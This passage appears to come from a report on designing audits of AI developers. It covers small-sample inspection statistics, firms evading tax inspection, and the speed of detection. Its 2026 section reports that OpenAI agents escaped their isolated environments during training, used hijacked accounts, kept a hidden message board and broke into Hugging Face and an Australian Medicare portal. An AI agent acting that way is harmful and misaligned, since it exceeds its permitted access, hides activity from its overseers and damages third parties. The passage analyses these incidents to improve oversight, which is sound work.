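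Experiments that assign whole companies to a higher or lower inspection rate are nearly useless with five developers. There are only ten ways to choose two of the five for the higher rate, so even the most favourable result would have a one-in-ten chance of arising by luck. That chance falls to about 3 percent with seven developers and three chosen, and to about 0.4 percent with ten developers and five chosen. Switching each developer between rates every quarter would give more comparisons, but deterrence from one quarter may carry over into the next.

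| Method | What the regulator needs | Use with five to ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint estimation | Hundreds of recorded inspections, random assignment of inspectors | Only for records that auditors sample in large numbers |
| Random baseline | A complete list to draw from and the same procedure each year | Good for logs, weak for rare events |
| Planted violations | A trusted insider, inspectors who don't know, safe removal afterwards | Good: the number of plants matters, not the number of firms |
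| Second inspection | Repeated access and a team with a different method | Good, if the first team finds enough to compare |
| Varying the rate | Announced rates and an equal measure of violations at each rate | Very weak across five firms, better across ten or within firms |

With so few developers, planted violations and second inspections are the best place to start. They can show within one audit cycle whether d is closer to 0.1 or 0.6, which the regulator needs to know before it can interpret anything else.

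### Signs of evasion

Firms may cluster just below the size at which closer inspection begins. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, studied this in Spain, where a special tax unit monitors firms with more than €6 million in reported revenue. The tax rules are the same above and below that threshold, but the unit has more auditors per taxpayer. They found that an unusual number of firms reported revenue just under €6 million.

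In a 2015 working paper, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimated that firms cut their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6 percent. Among the firms that moved below the threshold, the average reduction was between €276,000 and €520,000. To tell whether these firms had produced less or only reported less, the researchers compared costs. Relative to revenue, firms just below the threshold reported higher spending on materials and lower wages than firms just above it. Overstating materials and understating wages both reduce tax, and firms that had only produced less would not show this combination. The response was also stronger in industries whose sales leave a clear paper trail, where extra auditors have more records to check.

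Bunching shows that firms take inspections seriously enough to avoid them, but it also means that the regulator is not inspecting some of the firms it meant to cover. The Spanish data included more than 80 percent of registered businesses of the relevant size over 13 years, whereas seven AI developers are too few to show bunching. A regulator can instead examine individual cases near a threshold, such as a training run declared at 9.5 × 10²⁵ calculations when the law applies from 10²⁶, and compare the declaration with the developer's computing records.

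Violations can also move to areas that inspectors don't examine. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez describe research from Ecuador, where firms facing better checks on their revenue misreported their costs instead. In the United States, small businesses responded to new reports on their credit card sales by claiming higher expenses, which left their reported taxable income almost unchanged. In both countries, a tax office that looked only at revenue would have recorded a large improvement. In an AI company, the equivalent might be a perfect testing record for public models while more and more of the work moves to internal models that auditors don't cover. An auditor can watch for this by tracking the share of the company's total computing that goes to systems covered by the audit.

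It is also a bad sign if outsiders keep finding violations before the inspectors do. Their findings can be used to estimate how often the audit detects violations. If journalists and researchers expose eight violations within the audit's scope, and the auditors had already found two of them, the audit's overall probability of detecting violations of that kind is about 25 percent. This estimate may be too high for hidden violations, since outsiders mostly notice what is visible from outside.

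### Who noticed first in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long such discoveries take. During OpenAI's internal tests and training, AI agents escaped their isolated computing environments and got into other organisations' systems. The most serious intrusion was into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Another agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

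OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates of the main intrusion and earlier escapes onto the internet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from government documents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports an earlier episode that an independent researcher discovered.

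| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When OpenAI knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing of Hugging Face through two hijacked accounts | From 13 May | An independent researcher found the wider probing in September | Partly by August, when it disclosed the theft of one user's credential | Partly in August, more fully in September |
| Agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | Late May | 26 August |
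| Break-in at the Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, in a later review of its records | By 12 August | 24 September, Australian time |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; an OpenAI alert flagged related activity on 19 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |

Google was affected as well as OpenAI. One of its Gemini models entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to a brief Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

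Outsiders found the problem first in two of the four cases in the table, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public. The internal discoveries did not lead to quick action. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in May, but the company says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' hidden message board or understand its significance. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company conceded that early signals could have led to an earlier response.

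In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the break-in and another 29 to email the Australian agency responsible. The email then sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public, and Information Age reports that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government's own systems had not detected the break-in. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

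No auditor had examined these incidents and missed them, so they can't be used to calculate an audit's detection power. They are also poor evidence about deterrence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on hacking exercises set by OpenAI, but OpenAI did not direct them to attack other organisations' systems. The prospect of an audit can't deter a company from something it doesn't know is happening, although it might persuade the company to monitor its agents better.

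The delays show how easily a yearly visit could come too late. The Hugging Face intrusion began 46 days after the agents' first recorded escape onto the internet. An auditor who visited on one random day a year would have had about a 13 percent chance of arriving in that period, and would still have had to recognise the problem. Monthly visits would have guaranteed at least one visit in that period. An auditor who asked OpenAI in July for a list of incidents could have received an honest answer that left out the Medicare break-in, because the company may not yet have known about it.

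Yearly audits can still be useful. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching records of what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. An auditor with the same records could have looked for it months later, too late to prevent the break-in but in time to reveal others like it. Such searches matter because the table includes only incidents that have been discovered. Any that take a year or more to surface are still missing from it, so the typical delay may be longer than these cases suggest.

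An auditor could also test how quickly a company acts on its own warnings. The auditor could, with the agreement of one or two senior managers, plant a harmless imitation of an agent's escape in the company's records and measure how long the warning takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the run. In May and July 2026, this would have been more informative than counting the safeguards described in the company's policies.
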